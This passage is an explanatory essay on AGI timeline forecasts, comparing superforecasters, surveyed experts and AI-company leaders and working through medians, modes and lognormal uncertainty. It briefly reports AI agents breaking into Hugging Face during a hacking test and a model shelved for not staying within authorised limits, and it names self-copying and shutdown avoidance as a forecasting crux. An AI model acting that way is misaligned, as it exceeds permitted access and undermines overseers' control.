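Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Two steps with a 50% chance each will both succeed 25% of the time if they are unrelated, but 50% of the time if a single cause decides both. The paper cites a 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination, and so about a 2% chance of winning it. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably a strong one, so his chance of clearing the sixth is higher than 50%.

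Capable AI could be a common cause of this kind, since it might improve chips, robots and its own training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that engineers have long designed chips with computers without any sudden jump in progress, and that factories and power stations take years to build however clever the designer. They also suggest a test for readers who disagree: wherever several steps seem to succeed or fail together, keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Applied to their figures, it gives:

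| Which steps succeed or fail together | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None (the published estimate) | 0.4% |
| The three hardware steps | 1.4% |
| The three hardware steps, and separately the two software steps | 2.4% |
| All five technical steps | 6% |
| All ten steps | 16% |

Dependence between the steps can therefore raise the estimate at most fortyfold, to 16%, because a chain of events can't be more likely than its least likely step. Anyone who wants a higher figure has to dispute the cost estimate. Moving the deadline to 2100 raises the same framework's estimate to 41%, because that leaves time for research to succeed and for the world to recover from a war.

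LEAP's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out robots and allows five times the human cost. Under the paper's even spread, relaxing the cost limit fivefold adds about seven points to the 16%. Removing the robot step as well raises the published estimate only to about 1%, and the ceiling to about 23%. The superforecasters in LEAP gave AGI an even chance by 2047 only on the assumption that it arrives this century. Once their 20% chance that it doesn't is included, their answers imply about 40% by 2047. The four extra years beyond the paper's deadline can't account for so large a difference, so the typical superforecaster in 2026 was not reasoning from numbers like these.

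### Regulation and deliberate slowing

Governments have held back technologies that worked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite nuclear power since the 1970s, human cloning since the 1990s and, in the United States, home genetic tests from 2013 to 2017. They expect pressure for regulation to grow as AI nears human ability, because people will fear for their jobs and governments for their security. Still, they put the chance that nobody stops AI at 70%, which they admit is a guess. Leaving out regulation and AI's own warnings raises their overall estimate only from 0.4% to 0.6%.

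The AI newsletter Interconnects also raises the concern that a public backlash could stall AI as it stalled American nuclear power. Alexander thinks regulation is the strongest argument for a long diffusion gap, and it accounts for nearly all of his probability that the gap exceeds ten years. But he notes that regulators have delayed even the driverless-car company Waymo by only about five years. He also expects AI's success in jobs that need no government approval to win over regulators elsewhere.

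A possible delay pushes a forecaster's median date later even if the delay is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster who ignores regulation gives AGI a 15% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2050, rising evenly in between. She then decides there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will delay it by ten years. Her probability for 2040 falls to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 40%, and her median moves from 2040 to about 2044.

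The AI Futures Project deliberately leaves this adjustment out, since its dates assume the fastest feasible pace with no pauses. Pauses in 2026 have already contradicted that assumption. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the following month that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after further incidents and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

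Pausing for a few weeks barely changes a forecast of 2028. The pauses matter more as evidence of how companies behave when their systems do something alarming, which may happen more often as the systems improve. They are still weak evidence for delays of several years, because the companies paused voluntarily and could choose to resume.

A pause in training delays AGI under every definition, but withholding a finished model delays it only under definitions that require a product. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. If a company did the same with a model that met LEAP's standard of skill, an insider could say that AGI had arrived while a superforecaster on the panel could correctly answer that it had not.

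## How does wide uncertainty move a median date later?

A forecaster can think that 2032 is the most likely year for AGI and still give 2059 as her median year. AGI can't arrive before today, but it could arrive at any time in the next century or later. If she becomes less sure of the date, she can spread probability over only a few earlier years but a great many later ones, so her median can move decades later even if her most likely year stays the same.

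### The likeliest year and the median

The *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is convenient for modeling waits of this kind. Its width depends on one number, σ. The actual wait has about a two-thirds chance of falling within a factor of e^σ of the median. That range is 0.6 to 1.6 times the median wait when σ is 0.5, and 0.4 to 2.7 times when σ is 1.

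The peak of the curve, or *mode*, marks the likeliest moment of arrival. If m is the median wait, the height of the curve at time t is proportional to

(1/t) × exp(−(ln t − ln m)² / 2σ²).

The exponential part is highest when t equals m. The factor 1/t favours shorter waits and pulls the peak earlier, to ln t = ln m − σ². It follows that

median = mode × exp(σ²).

Suppose three people in 2026 agree that AGI is most likely to arrive in six years, but differ in how sure they are.

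| σ | Median wait | Median year | Chance of AGI by 2032 | Middle 80% of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 years | 2034 | 31% | 4 to 15 years |
| 1.0 | 16 years | 2042 | 16% | 5 to 59 years |
| 1.3 | 33 years | 2059 | 10% | 6 to 172 years |

The forecasters' medians are up to 25 years apart, even though they agree on the most likely year. The least certain forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI will come after that year.

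Real forecasts can have an even longer tail than this formula gives. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his middle 80% runs from 2027 to some year after 2050. Counting from 2026, a lognormal curve with the same median and the same 27% chance by 2028 would put the top of that range at about 2043. So one of the best-known advocates of early dates thinks a wait of 25 years is quite possible.

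The median of a skewed forecast also moves later as time passes without AGI. Ord divides Kokotajlo's probabilities by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. If AGI has not arrived when the current term ends in January 2029, the 28% drops out, and the midpoint of the remaining 72% falls at 64% on the original scale. Kokotajlo's median would then be early 2033, three years later than it is now, even if he had learned nothing else.

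### What do insiders' dates refer to?

Coverage of *AI 2027* shows how easily readers confuse a median date with the most likely one. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues began drafting it in January 2024, his median was 2027. By the time they published in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, so the year in the title was closer to a most likely date, or mode. Several newspapers later compared that year with the project's newer forecasts and reported a long delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that these articles compared an old mode with a different statistic, the date the project's new model gives when every input is set to its median. That date can differ from the median of many runs with varying inputs. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January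 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the AI 2027 scenario showed what he and his co-authors thought most likely, and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

A scenario can also give an earlier date than both the mode and the median. Suppose AGI needs five stages in a row, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A scenario that assumes the most likely outcome at every stage reaches AGI in five years, but the chance that every stage takes one year is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The most likely number of three-year stages is two, which is also the median, so the mode and median of the total are both nine years.

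Dario Amodei has worded his date in at least three ways. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027, which describes the mode, or most likely date. In the same month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, he told the World Economic Forum that "we will have" such systems by then. A month later he wrote "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". With that limit, his most likely year and his median can't differ by more than a few years.

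Other company leaders have given just as little probability to a late arrival. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that AGI would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which puts his median no later than January 2029. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, gave a probability of "~100%" that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. None of these forecasts can be the peak of a broad curve whose median lies in the 2040s, so these men and the superforecasters really disagree about how long AGI could take.

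Ord thinks some of the wider dispute involves less disagreement than it seems to. People worried about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter enormously even if it is unlikely. More cautious people reply that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Both claims are true under Ord's own forecast for *transformative AI*, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years.

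### Did superforecasters have wider forecasts?

Wider uncertainty could explain the superforecasters' later median only if they were less certain than the people they disagreed with, but in the XPT they were more certain than the AI experts. A lognormal curve that roughly fits the superforecasters' 5%, 50% and 95% dates for advanced AI (2035, 2060 and 2120) has a width (σ) of 0.63 and peaks around 2048. The curve for the AI experts' dates (2029, 2046 and 2100) is wider, with a σ of 0.77, and peaks earlier, around 2036.

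The experts were slightly less certain relative to the length of the wait. If the superforecasters had shared the experts' most likely year but kept the width of their own curve, their median would have been about 2042. Their actual median was later because their whole curve for advanced AI was later. The fit is only approximate because each of the three dates is a group median that may come from a different person, and there were only nine AI experts.

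If AGI arrives this century, the LEAP experts' forecasts give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A curve through those dates has a σ of about 0.83 and peaks around 2038. The typical LEAP expert's median is therefore 20 years later than Kokotajlo's, but their likeliest year is only ten years later, though Kokotajlo's target is harder and his forecast isn't conditional on arrival this century. The gap is probably also smaller at the likeliest year for the LEAP superforecasters, whose conditional median was 2047, but the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't report their quartiles in its highlights.

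This effect is most extreme in forecasts from base rates. Under Laplace's rule, AGI is less likely to arrive in each year than in the one before, so the likeliest year is always the next one, but the median is 2097. A superforecaster who reasons this way gets a late median from a low and uncertain annual chance, without picking a likeliest year.

The formula doesn't apply to someone who settles on a median first. If the XPT superforecasters had kept their median of 2060 and widened their forecast, the most likely year would have moved earlier and the chance of early arrival would have risen. With σ at 0.63, the chance of advanced AI before 2030 was under 1%. At σ = 1 it would have been 5%, with the most likely year in the mid-2030s, and at σ = 1.3 it would have been 10%, with the most likely year around 2030.

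Wide uncertainty therefore moves the median later only for forecasters who start from a most likely date. XPT forecasters gave their 5%, 50% and 95% years, and LEAP panellists gave a median and quartiles. Neither survey recorded which year they thought most likely or which number they thought of first, so nobody knows how many superforecasters start from a most likely date.

### What if AGI never comes?

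A forecaster who thinks AGI may not arrive this century gives some probability to its arriving after 2100 or never, which moves her median later. If she gives AGI a probability p of arriving before 2100, her median is the year by which her probability of arrival, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, reaches 0.5 ÷ p. With the LEAP experts' p of 80% and their conditional dates, the median is around 2057. With the same dates and a p of 67%, it would be 2065. If p is below 50%, she has no median this century.

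That last case occurs even in groups known for early dates. Eleven members of Samotsvety Forecasting answered questions set by the FTX Foundation, a charitable fund, which defined AGI as AI with an economic effect comparable to fully replacing human labour. Their combined forecast was a 32% chance within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Individual forecasts ranged from 10% to 70% within 20 years and from 45% to 80% by 2100. The most doubtful member therefore had no median date before 2100, while the most confident had a median within 20 years.

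The 2057 figure combines medians from two different questions, so it is only an estimate for a panellist who is typical on both. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100, and their probabilities of it arriving by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, are 90%, 50% and 20% in some order. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. But the median of the panellists' overall probabilities for 2050 can range from 20% to 47.5%, depending on which answers belong to the same person. The institute could calculate the right figure from the individual answers.

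### Combining many forecasts into one

Averaging forecast dates doesn't work because the latest ones dominate the mean. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the mean time until machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For doing every occupation, the mean was 784,000 years and the median was 70. These figures come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the survey for AI Impacts.

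Katja Grace's team instead averages the *probabilities* that respondents give for each year, which gives a confident minority a lot of influence. If five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2045 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. Adamczewski uses the median, though he has very little confidence that it is the better choice. He found that it gives later dates than the mean at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones, which makes the combined forecast look narrower. He also gives equal weight to the task and occupation questions. His version gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, whereas the published task forecast reached 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. The median date therefore depends on how the analyst combines the answers and which questions count. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates and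 leaving out the median.

A combined forecast can be wide because each person is unsure or because people disagree. LEAP's researchers separate the two using the standard rule that the variance of the combined forecast equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. If two people each have a standard deviation of ten years and their means are 20 years apart, each part contributes 100, so disagreement accounts for half the variance. Across the 2025 LEAP questions that asked for a range, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation among experts and disagreement for 51%. None of those questions asked for an AGI date, but AGI forecasts probably contain plenty of both. The researchers warn that such a combined forecast is miscalibrated even when each member's forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen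 70% of the time.

The LEAP and XPT headline dates avoid this problem because they are medians of individual medians. Their weakness is that a minority who expect AGI very soon can change their dates a lot without affecting the group's figure.

| Forecaster | Target | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, XPT, 2022 | Advanced AI | 2035–2120 (middle 90%) | 2060 |
| AI domain experts, XPT, 2022 | Advanced AI | 2029–2100 (middle 90%) | 2046 |
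| Published researchers, 2023, combined by Adamczewski | Every task or occupation | 2048–2103 (middle 60%) | 2073 |
| Experts, LEAP, 2026 | AGI, given arrival before 2100 | 2039–2065 (middle 50%) | 2050 |
| Scott Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027–2045 (middle 50%) | 2034 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029–2126 (middle 80%) | 2038 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2026 | Top-expert level at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 to after 2050 (middle 80%) | 2030 |

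Both sides therefore give wide ranges. Ord notes that in Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, the middle 80% of every estimate spanned at least 50 years. The leaders who are nearly certain AGI will arrive by 2030 are the exception.

### Humility, or a failure to use evidence?

People ought to be less certain about distant events, because forecasts of them are less accurate. In IARPA's tournament, superforecasters' accuracy fell with distance even over a few months, and there are no comparable scores for forecasts decades ahead. Hadshar notes that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than specialists, but that there is little evidence that their advantage extends to technical subjects, distant dates or events unlike those they have forecast before.

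Large recent changes in AGI forecasts are another reason to use wide ranges. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland in 2021 gave transformative AI roughly a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. By January 2026 his median for AGI, a slightly different target, was the start of 2035. On Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. Forecasters who had put narrow ranges around the earlier figures would later have judged those ranges badly wrong.

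But general doubt can also move a forecaster's median later, without any argument about a particular obstacle to AI. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes his 25% chance of AGI after 2045 mainly to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", to a habit of expecting nothing dramatic to happen, and to some clever people expecting a long wait. If he dropped that quarter and scaled up the rest, his median would move from 2034 to about 2030 or 2031.

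Wide uncertainty should raise the odds of early dates as well as late ones. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of advanced AI before 2035 at 5%, and the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030 at 1%. Those are confident forecasts about the next eight to twelve years of a fast-moving technology. Forecasters who were simply unsure would have given those years more weight, so uncertainty can't be the main reason for the superforecasters' late date.

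Ord argues for wide forecasts because too many informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow range has to treat equally well-informed opponents as almost certainly wrong, although such opponents turn out to be closer to the truth about half the time. He suggests mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as a reasonable starting point. Their 2023 forecasts for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs overlapped a good deal despite very different medians. In a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader reported that taking other people's views into account made his median somewhat later and also raised his probability of very early arrival. Ord's own median was still 2038 when he spoke to Robert Wiblin in August 2026, but he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

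Deferring to people who disagree moves each side's forecast towards the other's. Suppose an insider gives AGI an 80% chance by 2035 and 95% by 2050, with a median of 2030, and a superforecaster gives 15% and 40%, with a median of 2057. Averaging the two forecasts with equal weight gives 47.5% by 2035 and 67.5% by 2050, so the combined median is about 2037. If both adopted the average, the insider's median would move seven years later and the superforecaster's 20 years earlier.

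## Do superforecasters know too little about machine learning?

Averaging an insider's forecast with a superforecaster's makes sense if the two are about equally well informed, but some critics think they aren't. These critics argue that superforecasters gave late dates in 2022 because they had no working model of how AI systems improve, and that a forecaster without one can't tell which trends matter.

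Peter McCluskey, an XPT superforecaster who worried about AI more than most of the others, thought his fellow superforecasters knew too little about machine learning. In his account, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length, many of them suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had ended in disappointment before. He could see why anyone who followed AI through headlines would think so, but he thought the industry had recently gone from overstating its progress to understating it. He wrote of the doubters, "I didn't find a way to get them to look closely enough".

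McCluskey wanted to measure how much of human cognition the most general AI could already replace. His impression was that the share had risen from under 1% a decade earlier to around 10% in 2022, and that the growth was faster than linear. If the figures were exactly 1% and 10%, the share would reach 100% in 2122 if it kept rising by nine points a decade, or in 2032 if it kept growing tenfold. Both forecasts fit the two past figures, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of what drives the increase. McCluskey thought he had that knowledge but admitted he had failed to turn his impressions into solid evidence.

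### What participants saw

McCluskey's main success was with someone who was mystified by how an AI could understand causality. The problem began to look solvable to this person after McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. The blogger Scott Alexander was unimpressed by such objections. He thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little even for a clever person.

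The superforecaster's doubt about causality was better founded than Alexander allowed. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Pearl's methods let a program calculate the size of an effect once somebody has supplied a diagram of what causes what. Nobody has a satisfactory way to learn the diagram from raw data, though language models have kept improving without a general solution.

McCluskey also criticized the specialists. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, although he saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants. Another participant complained in the comments that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with their technical critics. A biology specialist wrote that on the AI questions they went with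 what everyone else was predicting. If others did the same, it would help explain why the tournament's wider group of experts had the same median date for advanced AI, 2046, as its nine AI specialists.

A third commenter, whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster, denied deserving the title. They called the discussion barely better than ordinary internet argument and said only about a third of the group joined in. These are anecdotes from people who chose to write in, but they agree that participants had little chance to learn from one another. The organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions. Damien Laird, another participant, doubted that comment threads were suitable for topics this complex and had wanted to set up calls to identify the underlying disagreements.

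### What the teams wrote about scaling and data

By 2022 researchers had found that a language model's errors fall predictably as its builders add computing power, data and size. The *scaling hypothesis* is the further claim that this process can lead to AGI without any new theoretical breakthrough. Whether to believe it was probably the most important technical question in forecasting when AGI would arrive, and the XPT teams knew about it. In the rationales that Hadshar quotes, one team said the hypothesis had recently become more popular, which made early dates more credible. Another expected bottlenecks that more computing power and data couldn't overcome, but gave the opposite view a fair amount of probability and warned that most of its own members "might drastically underestimate" the coming advances. One team wrote that current AI research was a dead end for AGI, and some members of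 another thought AI would need a better understanding of human mental processes.

More than half of the researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll still expected a breakthrough to be necessary after four more years of scaling, so expecting one isn't a sign of ignorance.

One team argued that most human behaviour isn't yet digitised, so there would be no training data for most problems. Another observed that AI did well only where large, reliable data sets existed. Some forecasters thought a model that was both skilled and versatile might need more computing power and data than current trends would provide. But one team took Gato, a single DeepMind model that could perform many unrelated tasks, as proof that a unified system was possible.

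The quality of this reasoning varied. One team made the good technical point that colleagues who extrapolated the growth of the largest training runs were implicitly assuming that spending would keep rising as fast as it had. But several rationales included quantum computing among the things that might soon speed up AI, and quantum computers have played no part in training the large models built since. One team inferred a general slowdown from a review of machine learning in materials science.

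None of the passages Hadshar quotes gives a figure for how much a model improves with ten times the computing power. In several places the teams relied on choosing whom to believe. One suggested deferring somewhat to Ajeya Cotra, Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus crowd, since they had thought hard about the question. Another wanted to give less weight to people who predicted early dates, because the field was so uncertain and had few real experts. Forecasters who could judge the technical argument themselves would have less need to do either. But Hadshar quotes only selected passages, and the teams' summaries don't show what each member knew.

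If superforecasters had misunderstood the trends, they should also have expected slower near-term progress than experts did, but they mostly didn't. The two groups gave nearly the same forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030, though superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030. McCluskey concluded that much of the disagreement was about whether a system with rising scores is becoming more intelligent in general or only better at the test. Technical knowledge helps answer that question but wasn't enough to settle it in 2022.

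### Eighty hours of argument

One way to test the charge is to teach sceptical superforecasters more about machine learning and see whether they change their minds. The study closest to such an experiment is the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate on AI risk, held in April and May 2023 and described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the XPT and had written good rationales. They debated 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, some of whom had strong forecasting records. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested the first candidates for the concerned group.

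The two groups forecast whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

Critics of the XPT had said that superforecasters never heard the best arguments and never had time to absorb them, so this study supplied both. The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant also had the kind of live conversation that Laird had missed, a one-to-one video call with a member of the other group in which each had to summarise the other's position. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these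 calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Hardly any of this movement came from persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that resembled an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

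The sceptics understood the arguments they rejected. In a survey at the end of the study, participants gave the best arguments on each side, and each group's version of the other's case largely matched the original. Sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group was worried about the speed of progress, the difficulty of controlling AI systems and the commercial pressure to be careless. But as a reader noted under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, they left out the first item on the concerned group's own list, the claim that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

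Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that a lack of engagement didn't cause the disagreement. It is weaker evidence that a lack of technical knowledge didn't cause it. A juror can summarise a DNA expert's testimony accurately without being able to spot a mistake in it. When asked for the lowest future price of computing power, a main input to models like Cotra's, one sceptic wrote, "I’m operating completely outside of my area of expertise here". Another relied mostly on crude estimates of current trends. The sceptics had learned the arguments about AI over eighty hours, but some of them still couldn't check the numbers those arguments relied on.

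### Which questions would change their minds

The researchers also asked participants to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would shift their forecasts for 2100 the most on average. These questions would usually be settled by 2030. Because the shift is an average, a question about a one-in-a-million event scores badly even if the event would completely change the forecast.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered about 250 ideas for questions, put 33 of them to the participants for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for about an hour's work each. Among the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but said that a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned group would learn more from a "no", because years of progress without such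 abilities would reassure them. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to a question like this to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

Otherwise the two groups wanted to know different things. The most useful questions for the concerned group were about *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' most useful questions were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and about many of its capabilities, were not very useful to either group. If the sceptics had thought the risk was low mainly because they underrated the speed of AI progress, news of faster progress should have been among the things most likely to change their minds.

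The cruxes were bound to look small for the sceptics, however much they knew about machine learning, because someone who starts with a very low probability must expect that most of the time it won't change much. If she gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance, she can't consistently think it more than 10% likely that she will later give it 1% or more, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

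The way participants were selected is a bigger problem. The researchers chose sceptics who had held their opinions through four months of discussion in the XPT, so the sample left out anyone whom more information had already persuaded. One reader of the institute's summary thought that failing to persuade people picked for confident disagreement was weak evidence about superforecasters in general. Another replied that the XPT's superforecasters, who weren't picked for scepticism, hadn't changed their minds either. The reply has some merit, but those superforecasters hadn't done the reading or the calls.

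### Why beliefs about risk say little about dates

All of this evidence concerns forecasts of catastrophe, which have little to do with when a forecaster expects AGI. After the XPT, the organisers asked superforecasters for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Their median rose from 0.38% to 1%, still below the AI experts' 3%. A sceptic in the 2023 study could therefore have moved her AGI date decades earlier and barely changed the estimate of catastrophe that the researchers were tracking.

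The study came closest to dates with a question about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The gap is partly due to the wording. One reader observed that the question would count a world in which people willingly defer to AI advisers, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that the question was highly imperfect.

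The sceptics' reasons for forecasting a wait of four centuries are more useful than the date. They expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with driverless cars. They cited *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hardest for machines. They thought developers might run out of useful training data, or that firms and governments might not deploy powerful AI even if it existed. Two sceptics said in interviews that they expected limited gains from training on text, and would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data much as humans do. These claims are specific enough to refute, so the sceptics had at least a partial model of machine learning, even if it was wrong.

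### Do people who know more give earlier dates?

If superforecasters give late dates for AGI because they know too little about AI, then similarly skilled forecasters who know more about it should give earlier dates. Samotsvety's forecasters fit that pattern. They spent far more time on AI than the generalists did and gave a much earlier median year.

Samotsvety's members may have studied AI because they already expected AGI soon. Checking this would require their forecasts from before they took up the subject, and nobody seems to have recorded those. The members also disagreed widely about the chance of AGI within 20 years, so skilled forecasters who had studied AI could still expect AGI late.

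People with far more technical training often gave late dates as well. In 2022, the published researchers gave about the same date as the superforecasters, though for a harder target, and Ted Sanders was far more sceptical than the superforecasters despite having worked at OpenAI. The criticism would still be partly right if, as 80,000 Hours suggests, many researchers have never thought hard about trends across the field. The missing knowledge would then be an understanding of those trends, which a generalist can gain without learning to build a model.

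LEAP surveys people from different professions who were all chosen for their knowledge of AI. Its researchers found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff. If knowing how the systems work brought dates forward by a decade or more, the computer scientists' forecasts should stand out. But the smaller groups have only about 60 people each, so differences between them of less than roughly a third of a standard deviation could go undetected (1.96 × √(1/63 + 1/60) ≈ 0.35). The economists on the panel also study AI, so they may know the relevant trends nearly as well as the computer scientists.

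LEAP's question about time horizons is a better test for superforecasters, because a good answer depends on knowing a technical trend. In spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030. METR had just measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes log₂(480 ÷ 186) ≈ 1.4 doublings, or about eight months if the horizon doubles every six months and sixteen if it doubles every year, and both calculations end in 2027. Superforecasters were therefore closer to the trend than the experts were, though their date was still later than it implied. They had evidently caught up by then on whatever they had failed to follow in 2022.

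### How much knowledge explains, then and now

Studying AI could plausibly explain at most the 18 years between Samotsvety's median and the generalists' in 2022, and selection, ChatGPT and a different definition also contributed to that gap. The published researchers' forecasts suggest a much smaller effect, though they might have named an earlier year if they had faced the XPT's easier target. Limited technical knowledge probably accounts for several of the 14 years between superforecasters and the XPT's nine AI specialists, but a share above half would be hard to defend. The participants' accounts and the rougher passages in the rationales suggest that it explains at least some of the gap.

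Superforecasters have since given earlier dates, but a large revision after 2022 isn't special evidence that they had misunderstood the technology. The published researchers moved their own date 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised people who build these systems for a living.

By spring 2026, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than LEAP's experts, so there was no longer a lag behind those experts for ignorance of machine learning to explain. Ignorance can't explain much of the gap between superforecasters and company leaders either, because LEAP's computer scientists and industry staff know the published research and, as a group, don't expect AGI by 2030. Company leaders also see their own models before the public does, and superforecasters couldn't have gained that knowledge by reading more.

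## Is it reasonable to discount what lab insiders say?

Leaders and staff of AI companies know what the companies are testing in private. They predict much earlier dates for AGI than superforecasters do, but they also gain from being believed, so many outsiders routinely discount their claims. Checking the claims whose dates have passed shows where this discounting has worked and where it has led outsiders to underestimate what the companies had built.

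### Why insiders might be wrong

An AI company needs investors, customers and recruits long before it makes a profit, and predicting an early date for AGI helps attract all three. The sums involved have grown. According to *The making of Anthropic*, the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in what press coverage called the largest flotation ever. Suppliers have the same motive. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, called 2025 "the year of AI agents", Fortune (2025) reported that October.

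Selection would bias insiders' forecasts towards early AGI even if the insiders were sincere and well informed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, told Fortune in March 2025 that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join the companies pursuing them.

Colleagues also share assumptions, so they can all be wrong for the same reason, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. By 2025 the companies were training models to reason through problems in mathematics and code. Many people expected the skill to carry over to everyday tasks, because earlier training in following instructions had carried over remarkably well. According to 80,000 Hours, the new models became much better at maths, logic and coding but not at booking a flight or organising an event.

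By February 2025, the complaint that insiders' dates keep slipping was common enough to be an Axios headline, *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025). Some of the slippage is real, but some comes from comparing different targets. In 2023 Dario Amodei said something roughly human-level might be two or three years away, and early in 2025 he again gave a date two or three years off. But in 2023 he meant a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which arguably arrived on time, while in 2025 he meant AI better than almost all humans at almost all things.

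### Claims that have come due

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, not all by insiders. By September 2026 the site had settled five and judged one of them correct. That 20% is a poor estimate of how often insiders are right, because the claims with the most aggressive deadlines come due first. The table includes three of the five settled predictions and two company figures that outsiders could later compare with events.

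| Claim | Who and when | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
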